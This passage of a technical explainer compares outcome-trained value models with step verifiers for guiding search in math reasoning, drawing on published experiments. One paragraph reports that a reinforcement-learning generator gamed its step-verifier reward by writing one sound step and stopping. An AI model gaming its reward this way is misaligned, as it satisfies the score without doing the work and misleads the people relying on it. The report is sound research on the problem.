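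In the baker problem, suppose 100 solutions start with "48 rolls". On average, 80 of them go on to "8 bags", and 76 of those are right. The other 20 go on to "$144", and 2 of those still reach the right answer. The best scores are 78/100 = 0.78 after "48 rolls", 76/80 = 0.95 after "8 bags" and 2/20 = 0.10 after "$144". These equal the values calculated from the generator's probabilities. At the last token, where the answer is visible, the same network acts as an ordinary outcome verifier.

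Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, works too, because it has the same minimum as squared error, 0.3, in the example with ten solutions. Absolute error doesn't work, because it would give 3(1 − v) + 7v = 3 + 4v, which is smallest at v = 0. The model would learn to score 0 for any prefix that fails more often than it succeeds.

### The training recipe

Yu and colleagues call their model an outcome-supervised value model (OVM). They first fine-tuned a generator, either Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B, for two passes through the training problems, with a line break marking the end of each step. They then sampled 100 solutions of up to 400 tokens for each problem, at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls how varied the samples are). A program marked each answer and copied the mark to every token of its solution.

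The value model starts as a copy of the generator, with a small extra layer that outputs one number at each token. Training minimises the squared error between these numbers and the copied marks, together with the usual loss for predicting the next token. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model was trained for one pass over 747,300 solutions to 7,473 problems. For Game of 24, it was trained for ten passes over 90,000 solutions to 900 puzzles.

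The labels require little annotation. Training the GSM8K model took one reference answer for each of 7,473 problems, while labelling the steps of the same solutions would take about 2.6 million judgements. Yu and colleagues used the trained model to guide beam search on both sets of problems, which worked much better than unguided sampling.

### What the proof assumes

The formula c/k describes the training data. For it to give the value of a prefix, many sampled solutions must pass through that prefix. The network must also be flexible enough to give each prefix its own best score, since the proof adjusts each score separately, as if the model were a lookup table. Finally, the generator that later continues the prefix must be the one that produced the samples.

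The first two conditions conflict in practice, because most long prefixes occur only once. Suppose a generator has five equally likely ways to write each step. Of 100 sampled solutions, about 20 share any given first step and about 4 share any given first two. After three steps there are 125 possible prefixes for 100 solutions, so many of the prefixes that occur belong to only one solution. Real solutions can differ in every word, so they usually diverge sooner. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about preference data, where a typical prefix has only one or a few complete continuations.

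If a prefix occurs only once, k is 1 and the formula gives either 0 or 1. A network flexible enough to reach the minimum described in the proof would memorise how that one solution ended. To estimate value, the network must fall short of this minimum and give similar prefixes similar scores, so that the scores reflect the average of their marks. The proof gives the right training target, but a real network gets near it by generalising, which the proof does not cover.

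A single mark is a noisy estimate of a prefix's value. If the value is 0.78, the mark is 1 with probability 0.78 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is √(0.78 × 0.22) ≈ 0.41. To reduce the error to about 0.05, the network would have to average over roughly 70 independent solutions with similar prefixes. A 100-token solution gives the network 100 labels, but they are all copies of one outcome, so if that outcome was a fluke, all 100 labels reflect it.

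Yu and colleagues acknowledge that outcome labels may require a much larger dataset than step labels and that they did not test how well the model generalises to other kinds of problem.

Rashid and colleagues consider it a defect that a prefix's value depends on the model that continues it. In their example, one prefix leads with equal probability to a response worth 6 or one worth −6, while another always leads to a response worth 4. The first has an average value of 0, so a value model scores the second higher, although only the first can lead to the best response. They would instead score each prefix by its best continuation.

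The second prefix is better if the program will sample only one continuation, but the first is better if it can sample ten and reliably pick the best, since the chance that all ten are worth −6 is about one in a thousand. A token-level verifier estimates the chance that a single, unguided continuation will succeed, so a guided search that chooses well among several continuations should succeed more often than the verifier estimates.

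A related problem arises when the training data do not reflect what the generator would write. When marks come from preference pairs, the counterpart of copying is to assume that every prefix of the preferred response beats the matching prefix of the rejected one. Rashid and colleagues showed in 2024 that, with unlimited data, this teaches a model the probability that a response extending one prefix will beat a response extending another. In 2025 they pointed out that this probability comes from the dataset. If the dataset pairs a good beginning with mostly bad endings, the model will underrate that beginning, even if the generator would finish it well. Yu and colleagues avoid this by drawing all their samples from the generator.

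### Comparisons on finished solutions

Token-level verifiers existed before the proof. The default verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 made a prediction after every token. They noted that it could be viewed as a value function, but they used it only to rank complete solutions.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained a solution-level verifier. The token-level one learned more slowly at first, as expected from its noisier labels, but ended up better. It was still improving late in training, while the solution-level verifier soon began to overfit its training examples. They suggested that predicting the result throughout a solution, rather than only at the end, encourages a model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the right answers.

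A further experiment used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorising. This greatly improved the solution-level verifier and brought it to about the same level as the token-level one. On finished solutions, copying the labels may therefore have helped mainly by preventing overfitting, which other methods can also do. The experiment does not show that the two verifiers would be equally good on prefixes, where dropout gives a solution-level verifier no new information about what to predict.

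Cobbe and colleagues looked at scores within solutions in five hand-picked examples. In a few, a 175-billion-parameter verifier's scores were inconclusive at first and rose as a correct solution progressed. In another, the score fell after the solution gave a total of $64 instead of the correct $88. A value estimate should change in this way, but these examples can't establish how often the verifier's scores do.

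"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The paper inferred that the verifier may rely on fairly coarse signs of a good solution rather than a thorough check. Coarse signs could be enough to estimate value, since a value model has to predict how its generator's solutions tend to end, not prove that each step is right.

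More recently, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared outcome labels with step labels in a wider range of subjects in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They trained four kinds of verifier. Two gave a score directly, and two wrote a critique before giving a verdict. In each pair, one was trained on the correctness of final answers and the other on the correctness of each step. The models trained on steps are step verifiers in the sense used here. The direct outcome model is a solution-level verifier, because its loss includes only the complete solution.

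In mathematics, where human annotators labeled the steps, the direct step verifier beat the direct outcome verifier. With a 1.5-billion-parameter network, the outcome verifier did worse than majority voting. The verifiers that wrote critiques did better than the direct ones, and among them the one trained on outcomes was slightly ahead.

The results were different on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and health. The critique-writing outcome verifier was best overall, the direct outcome and step verifiers were about equal, and the critique-writing step verifier was not competitive. The ranking was the same when Lee and colleagues chose among solutions from four other generators.

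Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a step verifier has more chances to make a mistake in a long solution, and the first-error rule leads it to undervalue solutions that recover. In one mathematics test set, 15.3% of solutions contained a wrong step but ended in the right answer, and the step verifiers were especially inaccurate on these. The second is that the step labels were less reliable than the answer labels, because another language model had labelled the steps for the 14 fields, while a program could check the multiple-choice answers exactly. When Lee and colleagues added artificial errors to the human step labels in mathematics, the direct step verifier performed much worse.

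The comparison is partly between clean labels and noisy ones, so it does not prove that outcome labels are better in principle. But it undermines the claim that more detailed labels always make a better verifier.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the outcome verifiers' scores depended only on the final answer. They kept the last step of each solution and replaced the earlier ones with steps from other solutions. The outcome verifiers became much less accurate, so their scores must have depended on the reasoning as well as the answer. All these tests used complete solutions, so they are useful for choosing a verifier for best-of-N but don't show how well any of the four would score an unfinished solution.

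### Whether outcome labels can replace step labels

A separate line of theory asks whether outcome labels contain enough information to do the work of step labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed set of n solutions with H steps each. Every step has a hidden reward, and the label on a solution is the sum of its rewards. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums match the labels, then uses them to judge a new generator. If J is the new generator's true average reward and Ĵ is the estimate from the learned step rewards, then with high probability

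|Ĵ − J| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new generator takes some step in some situation and how often the old data contain that step in that situation.

The formula contains no term that grows exponentially with H. Jia and colleagues conclude that, given good coverage, learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from steps, apart from factors that are powers of H. The result is surprising because the learned rewards could be far too high at step 3 and far too low at step 7 and still add up to the right total.

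Their proof deals with this by using situations that many solutions share. Suppose many beginnings lead to the same situation, and what follows depends only on that situation. If the errors in the learned rewards varied greatly between beginnings, the errors in any single ending could not cancel them all, and many of the sums would be wrong. A good fit to the sums therefore limits how much the errors can vary.

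This argument fails for language models. If the situation is the entire text so far, every situation has exactly one beginning, and an ending can cancel that beginning's errors exactly. Jia and colleagues note, in their discussion of training on preferences, that when each token is added to the text, covering individual steps amounts to covering whole solutions, which can be exponentially harder. If a new generator makes each step of some solution 1.1 times as likely as the old one did, the whole solution becomes about 117 times as likely after 50 steps and 190 million times as likely after 200.

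The guarantee also applies only to a generator's average reward, so the learned reward for any given step may be wrong. When the last situation contains the full text, assigning the whole reward to the last step and 0 to every earlier step fits the sums perfectly. Rashid and colleagues described the same uninformative solution for solution-level verifiers.

Jia and colleagues also prove that, when the learner can sample continuations, the advantage of each step (the change in value it causes) can serve as its reward in training, but that using the value reached after each step as the reward can lead to a bad generator. Suppose every problem starts at a value of 0.6. One solution passes through values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 and then fails, and another passes through 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and then succeeds. Adding up the values, including the final 0 or 1, gives 2.7 for the failure and 2.5 for the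 success. Adding up the advantages gives −0.6 for the failure and +0.4 for the success, because the intermediate values cancel and leave only the result minus the starting value.

Later papers show that the number of solutions needed to learn from outcome labels depends heavily on whether step rewards add up. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove that when rewards do add up, outcome labels require more solutions than step labels by a factor of H, the number of steps, and that no algorithm can avoid this. The number required then grows as H⁴. If a solution instead earns its reward only when every step succeeds, the number grows as 2ᴴ in the worst case, even with good coverage.

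If a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the data contain random choices, only about one solution in a million succeeds. All the others get a 0, whether they went wrong at one step or at ten. Mathematics is similar when mistakes go uncorrected, since a single one can ruin the answer. But generators don't choose at random, and one that already solves a third of its problems produces many solutions marked 1 as well as many marked 0.

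Some other results are also discouraging:

- Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that gathers its own data. Outcome labels are often sufficient, but they construct a two-step problem where the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward function. With step labels it grows only as the square.
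- *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) divides each attempt into m segments and gives a yes-or-no label to each. The cost of learning contains a factor of exp(H·r/2m), where r is the largest reward for a step. If H·r is 20, this factor is about 22,000 for one label at the end and 2.7 for ten labels along the way.

These problems make it harder to work out what each step contributed or to find the best possible generator. A token-level verifier has an easier task because it only predicts how solutions end. A sampled solution's final grade is a direct but noisy observation of the value of every prefix in it, so the verifier doesn't have to infer a hidden reward.

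The claim that outcome-only verifiers fail on prefixes is therefore correct for answer checkers. It is also correct for solution-level verifiers, in the sense that nothing in their training makes their scores on prefixes reliable. Whether it holds for token-level verifiers depends on how much data they have and how noisy that data is. The hardest case is a problem that the generator almost never solves. Agrawal and colleagues found that, before training, all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's sampled solutions were wrong for 42% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and for 79% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. On such a problem, every copied label is 0, even for the most promising prefix.

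## Step verifiers: why a correct step may not lead to the answer

Step labels can show which attempts began well even when every attempt at a problem failed, because most failed attempts contain several correct steps before the first mistake. In the main phase of Lightman and colleagues' 2023 labelling project, only 13.2% of the solutions ended correctly, but 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct.

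### Labels up to the first mistake

The project produced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The annotators knew the right final answer but saw no reference solution, so that they would not favour one approach over another. They marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise.

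At first, annotators labelled several candidate next steps at a time, and the solution continued from a positive one picked at random, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made almost no progress. Lightman and colleagues then switched to having annotators label complete solutions, stopping at the first negative step.

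They stopped at the first mistake for two reasons. First, this kept the comparison with outcome labels simple. If a solution is correct, both kinds of label give the same information. If it is wrong, both show that it contains a mistake, and the step labels also show where the first one is. Second, a person judging a solution without an answer to check it against has to look for the first mistake anyway, so marking its position takes little extra work.

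The network reads the solution and predicts a label after the last token of each step. Gadetsky and colleagues write out what first-error labels mean for training. Let cₜ be the predicted probability that step t is correct. The probability that the first mistake is at step j is then

P(first mistake at j) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cⱼ₋₁ × (1 − cⱼ)

If the first three scores are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30, the model's probability that the first mistake is at step 3 is 0.99 × 0.98 × (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.68. Training raises this probability for the step the annotator marked as the first mistake. Steps after that step don't appear in the formula, so the network has no target for them.

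In Lightman and colleagues' main result, a step verifier choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem got 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems right. Their outcome verifier was only slightly better than majority voting, and the step verifier beat both by a margin that grew with the number of solutions. However, the two verifiers had learned from different data. The step verifier's annotators had mostly seen wrong solutions that an earlier verifier rated highly, while the outcome verifier learned from a much larger random sample. To compare the methods on the same data, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models on identical sets of solutions labelled by the large step verifier, and the models trained on step labels again did better. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the large step verifier scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome verifier and 61.3% for majority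 voting.

All these tests chose among finished solutions.

### Combining the step scores

A step verifier gives one score per step, and a program needs a single number to rank solutions. The usual options are the product of the scores, the lowest score and the last score. Three invented solutions show how they differ:

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.30, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
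| five steps at 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| twenty steps at 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Multiplying the step scores penalises long solutions, as Lightman and colleagues note. Taking the minimum avoids this, but it ignores how many steps are doubtful. Using the last score makes sense only if that score covers the whole prefix and not just the final line. The verifier in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* is meant to judge whole prefixes, and an error still counts even if a later step corrects it. An ideal verifier of this kind can therefore lower its score as the solution grows but never raise it, whereas value can rise and fall many times.

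In practice, the rule for combining step scores makes little difference to best-of-N results. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, counting neutral steps as either positive or negative, and all four versions scored between 77.4% and 78.2%. Gadetsky and colleagues compared the last score with the product for four generators, and the averages differed by at most about one point.

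The best of Lightman and colleagues' four versions counted neutral steps as positive. This discards the annotators' distinction between steps that make progress and steps that are merely correct. The loss is small when every solution is finished, because each one has already reached an answer. It could matter far more in guided search, where a program has to predict which unfinished solutions will reach one. None of the three ways to combine scores helps with that prediction, since they all summarise steps the generator has already written.

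### Correct steps that lead nowhere

In the Game of 24, each step combines two of the remaining numbers and puts the result back. Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The step 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, and from there (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. The step 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13. Its arithmetic is right and it follows the rules, but 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24.

The numbers 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24, which is easy to check by hand. If the next step combines 10 with one of the 13s, the result is 23, 3, −3, 130, 10/13 or 13/10, and the other 13 remains. Making 24 from that 13 would take 11, −11, 37, 312, 24/13 or 13/24, and none of these is among the results. If the next step combines the two 13s, the result is 26, 0, 169 or 1, and 10 remains. Making 24 from 10 would take 14, −14, 34, 240, 2.4 or 5/12, and again none of these is among the results.

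A good step verifier passes both opening steps because both are correct, but their values differ. The value after 4 + 9 = 13 is 0 for every generator, while the value after 13 − 9 = 4 depends on how often the generator goes on to reach 24. The only way to reach 24 from 4, 4 and 10 begins with 10 − 4 = 6. If the generator writes that step half the time and then finishes correctly nine times out of ten, the value is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

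Ordinary mathematics has the same problem. Lightman and colleagues give the example of simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which their generator did correctly in only 0.1% of attempts. Many trigonometric identities apply to the expression, and the hard part is choosing the ones that help. The step verifier identified a correct solution once the generator had produced one. But a correctly applied identity is a correct step even if it doesn't help simplify the expression, so a verifier that scores only correctness won't steer a search away from it.

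A stricter definition of a good step excludes some useless steps. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a logic solver to check steps that a generator has translated into formal logic. A step is valid if it follows from the premises and is consistent with them. A valid step is also *novel* if it is not a tautology (true whatever the premises are), does not restate a premise and does not already follow from the accepted steps. This rules out padding such as "either it is raining or it is not", but not irrelevant steps. Suppose the question is whether the streets are wet, and the premises include "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Carl". The step "Anna is taller than Carl" is valid and novel but does not help answer the question.

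A generator can also learn to exploit a score that ignores progress. Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with rewards only from a step verifier built without human labels. After about 100 rounds, the generator began to write one sensible step and stop. When asked for the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly split the equation into two cases and ended there. The training method based the reward on roughly the lowest step score. This may have encouraged the generator to stop early, because another step could lower the minimum but never raise it.

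### Wrong steps that the generator later repairs

A solution can also contain a wrong step and still succeed. Suppose a generator working with the same four numbers makes a subtraction error. It detects the error 60% of the time and always fails when it doesn't detect it. The other probabilities are as before.

| New line | Is this line correct? | Is the whole prefix free of error? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
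| 13 − 9 = 3, leaving 3, 4, 10 | no | no | 0.27 |
| Wait, 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4, 10 | yes | no | 0.45 |
| 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4, 6 | yes | no | 0.90 |
| 6 × 4 = 24 | yes | no | 1.00 |

The value after the first line is 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, while the value after the correct step 4 + 9 = 13 is 0. A search that ranked these two prefixes by correctness would keep the one ending in 4 + 9 = 13, even though only the other can lead to the right answer.

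The method of combining step scores matters much more here than in best-of-N. If the verifier gives the first line 0.05, neither the product nor the minimum can rise above 0.05, even after the solution reaches 24. The last step's score could be higher, but only if the verifier scores "6 × 4 = 24" independently of the earlier lines. When training labels stop at the first error, the training data contains no labelled steps after a mistake, so the verifier's scores for the last three lines depend entirely on how the network generalises.

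Rejecting a solution for a mistake it later corrects was a minor issue when solutions were short and generators rarely corrected themselves. Reasoning models now write traces with many false starts, and a step verifier could reject many successful traces for mistakes that no longer matter. This is wasteful when the goal is a correct answer, though reasonable when the argument itself must be clean.

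### Value models and step verifiers compared in search

Yu and colleagues tested whether any of this affects search results. They compared three verifiers, each starting as a copy of the same Llama2-7B generator and training on the same solutions:

- Their value model (OVM) learned from the final mark, copied to every token.
- An ordinary step verifier learned whether each step was correct.
- A third model learned whether each step was both correct and helpful. It is called the *helpful-step verifier* below.

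For the Game of 24, a program labelled a step as correct if the arithmetic was right and the step used only available numbers, each at most once. The program also listed all of the puzzle's solutions and labelled a step as helpful if it was part of one. The helpful labels therefore record whether a prefix is viable, meaning that 24 is still reachable, and not how likely the generator is to reach it.

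The two kinds of step label agreed in only 56.9% of cases. Every step on a path to a solution is also correct, so the other 43.1% of labelled steps must have been correct arithmetic that could not lead to 24.

In the next table, K is 20, so the generator produces 20 candidates at each step. The first row gives the accuracy when each verifier chooses among 20 complete solutions. The other rows give the accuracy of beam search when it keeps the stated number of partial solutions after each step. All figures are averages of three runs.

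| Partial solutions kept | Value model | Step verifier | Helpful-step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 20 (no search) | 65.3% | 60.3% | 61.7% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 53.3% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 78.0% | 27.7% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 78.7% | 24.0% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 9.7% | 78.7% |
| 1 | 76.7% | 6.0% | 72.7% |

In the paper's main comparison, value-guided search reaches 78.7%, while selection among complete solutions reaches 65.3% and 60.3%. The outcome verifier behind the 65.3% is the same network as the value model, but it scores finished solutions instead of prefixes. The 13.4-point difference therefore shows what search adds when the scorer stays the same. Yu and colleagues report the best of several beam widths, which slightly overstates the benefit of search, but every width they tried beat 65.3%.

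When the search kept four partial solutions, it succeeded 78.7% of the time with the value model and 24.0% with the step verifier. The search did worse the more it relied on the step verifier. When it kept only one partial solution, it succeeded 6.0% of the time, below the 11% the generator achieved by itself when it always wrote the most likely next token.

The share of correct solutions among the final 20 candidates helps to explain this. It was 8.8% without search and never rose above 9.2% when the step verifier guided the search, so the verifier was no better than chance at picking promising beginnings. The search also made the candidates less varied. If all 20 share a beginning that cannot lead to the answer, they all fail, whereas 20 independent attempts have a fair chance of including a correct solution. The value model raised the share to 46.7% when the search kept four partial solutions,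 and to 76.7% when it kept one.

The helpful-step verifier did about as well as the value model and learned faster, so the step verifier failed because of what its labels measured, not because it used step labels. The comparison also suggests that in this game it is enough to know whether 24 is still reachable. That may not be enough where solutions are long and almost any prefix could in principle still lead to the answer.

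With 100 candidates per step, the best search accuracy was 98.3% for the value model, 96.7% for the helpful-step verifier and 88.7% for the step verifier. Even random sampling works well with that many attempts. Choosing among 100 complete solutions, without search, gave 95.3% with the outcome verifier and 93.3% with the step verifier, so search guided by the step verifier was again less accurate than either.

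On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, the verifiers were nearly tied. GPT-4, which had the right answers, labelled each step as correct, incorrect or unnecessary. The ordinary step labels counted unnecessary steps as good and the helpful-step labels counted them as bad. The best result for each method with the Llama2-7B generator was:

| Method | Value model | Step verifier | Helpful-step verifier |
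|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among 20 complete solutions | 65.5% | 66.4% | 66.6% |
| Search, K = 20 | 69.0% | 69.6% | 71.3% |
| Choose among 100 complete solutions | 71.9% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| Search, K = 100 | 73.8% | 72.2% | 74.9% |

Here, guiding the search with the step verifier raised the share of correct final candidates from 32.9% to 65.9% at K = 20, and the value model raised it to 65.8%. The value model was clearly worse when the search kept a single partial solution out of 20, scoring 55.9% against 66.8% for the step verifier. With a stronger generator, Mistral-7B, value-guided search gained less than a point over selection at K = 20 and nothing at K = 100.

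Yu and colleagues' main explanation is that correct steps and helpful steps are almost the same on GSM8K, where the two kinds of label agreed in 98.6% of cases. This figure means that GPT-4 called 1.4% of steps unnecessary, though they describe it as correct steps leading to correct outcomes 98.6% of the time. Correct steps are also common in solutions that go wrong later, and about two thirds of this generator's solutions went wrong. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on only about 86% of labels in a sample of 116 solutions, so the 1.4% is uncertain.

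The explanation is still plausible. School problems have few correct steps that do not help reach the answer, and a correct intermediate quantity remains available for later steps, whereas a number in the Game of 24 can be used only once. Most failures then come from mistakes, which a step verifier is trained to find. Yu and colleagues add that GSM8K is a small dataset for the difficulty of the task, which favours the more detailed labels.

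In the Game of 24, the outcome verifier was slightly better than either step verifier at choosing among complete solutions. This is consistent with some errors being repaired or harmless. Yu and colleagues found solutions with a wrong intermediate step and a right final answer, which step verifiers reject. However, the accuracies varied by four to five points between runs, so the gap at K = 20 could be chance.

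### Perfect checking in a proof assistant

The step verifiers in these experiments were neural networks that make mistakes, so a better verifier might close the gap. Formal mathematics offers a way to test this, because a program can check steps almost perfectly.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It displays the facts established so far and the goals that remain. The user changes this state with commands called *tactics*, and Lean rejects any tactic that does not apply. A small core program, the kernel, then verifies the finished proof.

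Lean will still accept a step that leaves a goal that can't be proved. Suppose the goal is to show that some whole number n satisfies n × n = 16. Proposing n = 4 leaves the goal 4 × 4 = 16, which is true, while proposing n = 3 leaves 3 × 3 = 16, which is false. Lean accepts either step, because a proof of the new goal would prove the original one. It will also accept proofs of any number of true but irrelevant facts.

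A system that searches for proofs in Lean therefore still needs to estimate which states are promising. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its 3-billion-parameter network reads a Lean state and produces a list of tactics to try and an estimate of the state's value. A tree search uses both to select what to explore next, while Lean checks each tactic.

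AlphaProof's value estimates the total reward from a state until the attempt ends, not the probability of success. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so a value of −12 is an estimate that about 12 more tactics are needed. When a proof splits into several goals that must all be solved, only the longest branch counts. If one goal needs 3 tactics and another needs 7, the return from that point is −7, not −10.

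This value favours short proofs, whereas the success probability V is the same for a state that always leads to a proof in 5 tactics and one that always leads to a proof in 50. But this value can be the same for a state that risks failure and a state that always leads to a longer proof. Suppose that a failed attempt collects −1 per tactic until it runs out of time, after 155 tactics. A state that always leads to a proof in 20 tactics has a value of −20. So does a state that leads to a proof in 5 tactics 90% of the time and otherwise fails, because 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 155 = 20.

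AlphaProof's training shows the effect of better guidance. Lean's checking stayed the same throughout, but the network improved. By the end, the system could solve about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations per problem, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. Much of the difficulty therefore remains even with a perfect checker. The network had become better at both suggesting tactics and estimating value, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

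### Verifiers that reason before they score

Most step verifiers produce a score in one pass through the network. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained models called ThinkPRM to write a critique of each step before judging it. They had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, criticise solutions from PRM800K, and kept only the roughly one in five critiques that gave a readable verdict for each step and matched the human labels on every step. They then trained several reasoning models on 1,000 of these critiques, which covered about 8,000 step labels.

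The training made the models far better at finding mistakes. On olympiad problems from ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error, a 14-billion-parameter model's F1 score rose from 72.8 to 87.3. F1 balances missed errors against false alarms, and 100 is perfect. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 5.0 to 76.3, partly because more than half of its attempts before training had ended without a readable verdict.

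ThinkPRM also needed much less labelled data. It outperformed a direct step verifier with the same base model, trained on 712,000 labels, and it also did better on physics questions and programming tasks. In guided search on 100 competition problems, the small ThinkPRM beat the best existing verifier tested by more than 7 points at every beam width, and averaging the scores from four critiques added at least 5 more points.

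ThinkPRM can also evaluate long, self-correcting traces, although its training examples were short. Khalifa and colleagues tested it on traces from Qwen3-1.7B, where it identified individual steps in the running text and was better than the alternatives at choosing among finished solutions. They also found that once ThinkPRM had labeled one step incorrect, it became more likely to label later steps incorrect even when they were right, which is a weakness when a trace repairs an earlier mistake.

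A verifier that reasons is therefore better at telling whether a step is correct, but the instructions used to produce its training critiques cover only correctness. The model writing the critiques must judge each step, criticise only the steps provided if the solution is incomplete, and stop at the first error. Under these instructions, an ideal critique of "4 + 9 = 13" would confirm that the sum is right and that 4 and 9 were available, then mark the step correct. The search results are probably good because, in problems like those in GSM8K, the main difficulty is avoiding mistakes.

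Khalifa and colleagues report that some of their untrained judges tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution. That is a fault in a step verifier, but it is close to what a value estimate requires. A reasoning model instructed to solve the problem could discover, for example, that 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24. On a harder prefix, however, its success or failure would show only whether the judge could finish the solution, while a value estimate concerns the generator. The direct way to estimate value is to have the generator continue from the prefix several times and count how often it succeeds.

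## Estimating value by sampling continuations

To estimate the value of the Game of 24 prefix that leaves 4, 4 and 10, a program can give the generator the problem and the prefix, have it write eight rollouts, and check each answer. If three of the eight make 24, the estimate is 3/8, or 0.375. The true value in the earlier example was 0.45, and another eight rollouts might give an estimate of 0.25 or 0.625.

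To label a whole solution, the program cuts it after step 1, samples k rollouts from there and records the share that succeed, then does the same after each later step. The method needs only a model to write the rollouts and a problem whose answer a program can check, so nobody has to read the steps.

Generating the rollouts takes most of the compute. If the completed solutions are about as long as the original, labelling M steps with k rollouts per step requires generating about k × M(M − 1)/2 new steps. With k = 8, that is 360 new steps for a ten-step solution and about 159,000 for a 200-step one.

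### Hard and soft labels

Much of the later work builds on *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used this procedure to train a verifier without human step labels. The paper calls the model that writes the rollouts the *completer*, because it can be a different model from the one that wrote the solution. It also defines two kinds of label. The *soft label* is the share of rollouts that succeed, and the *hard label* is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. For example, three successes in eight rollouts give a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1.

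Wang and colleagues had models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each write 15 solutions to every training problem. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. The completer, LLemma-7B, then continued every prefix of these solutions eight times. If the average solution had five steps, that would be nearly 18 million rollouts.

Math-Shepherd trained its verifier on hard labels, mostly for convenience, since a language model can learn a yes-or-no label as a choice between two tokens. When the verifier picked the best of 256 solutions from DeepSeek-67B, 93.3% of its picks on GSM8K were correct, against 92.6% for an outcome verifier and 88.2% for majority voting. On 500 MATH problems, the verifier scored 47.0%, the outcome verifier 45.3% and majority voting 45.4%.

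A network that learned these hard labels perfectly would not predict V. It would predict the chance that at least one of k rollouts succeeds:

P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − V)ᵏ

With k = 8, a prefix of value 0.3 gets a hard label of 1 with probability 0.94, and a prefix of value 0.9 gets one with probability almost exactly 1. Hard labels therefore hide most of the difference between a mediocre prefix and an excellent one, which matters when a search must choose between them.

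The meaning of a hard label also changes with the number of rollouts. The table gives the chance that a prefix gets a 1.

| Rollouts | V = 0.01 | V = 0.1 | V = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As k grows, the hard label comes to measure only whether the completer can reach the right answer from the prefix at all. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared their labels with hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer. The two agreed on 86% of steps with four rollouts, but agreement fell as they added more, probably because the completer sometimes reached the right answer even from a wrong step when given enough attempts. Soft labels moved steadily closer to the human labels as k increased, although verifiers trained on hard and soft labels performed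 about equally well.

### How large the sampling error is

The number of successes in k independent rollouts follows a binomial distribution. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, use this to write down the error of the estimate. On average the share of successes equals V, and its standard error is

√(V(1 − V)/k)

If a partial solution's true value V is 0.5 and we sample k = 8 rollouts, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.18, so estimates near 0.3 or 0.7 are common. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 rollouts.

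Finding a step's advantage means subtracting one value estimate from another, which increases the error. In the baker problem, writing "8 bags" raised the value from 0.78 to 0.95. With eight rollouts for each estimate, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0215 + 0.0059) ≈ 0.17, as large as the advantage itself. The fall to 0.10 after "$144" is nearly four times its standard error, so eight rollouts are enough to detect serious mistakes but not to rank reasonable steps.

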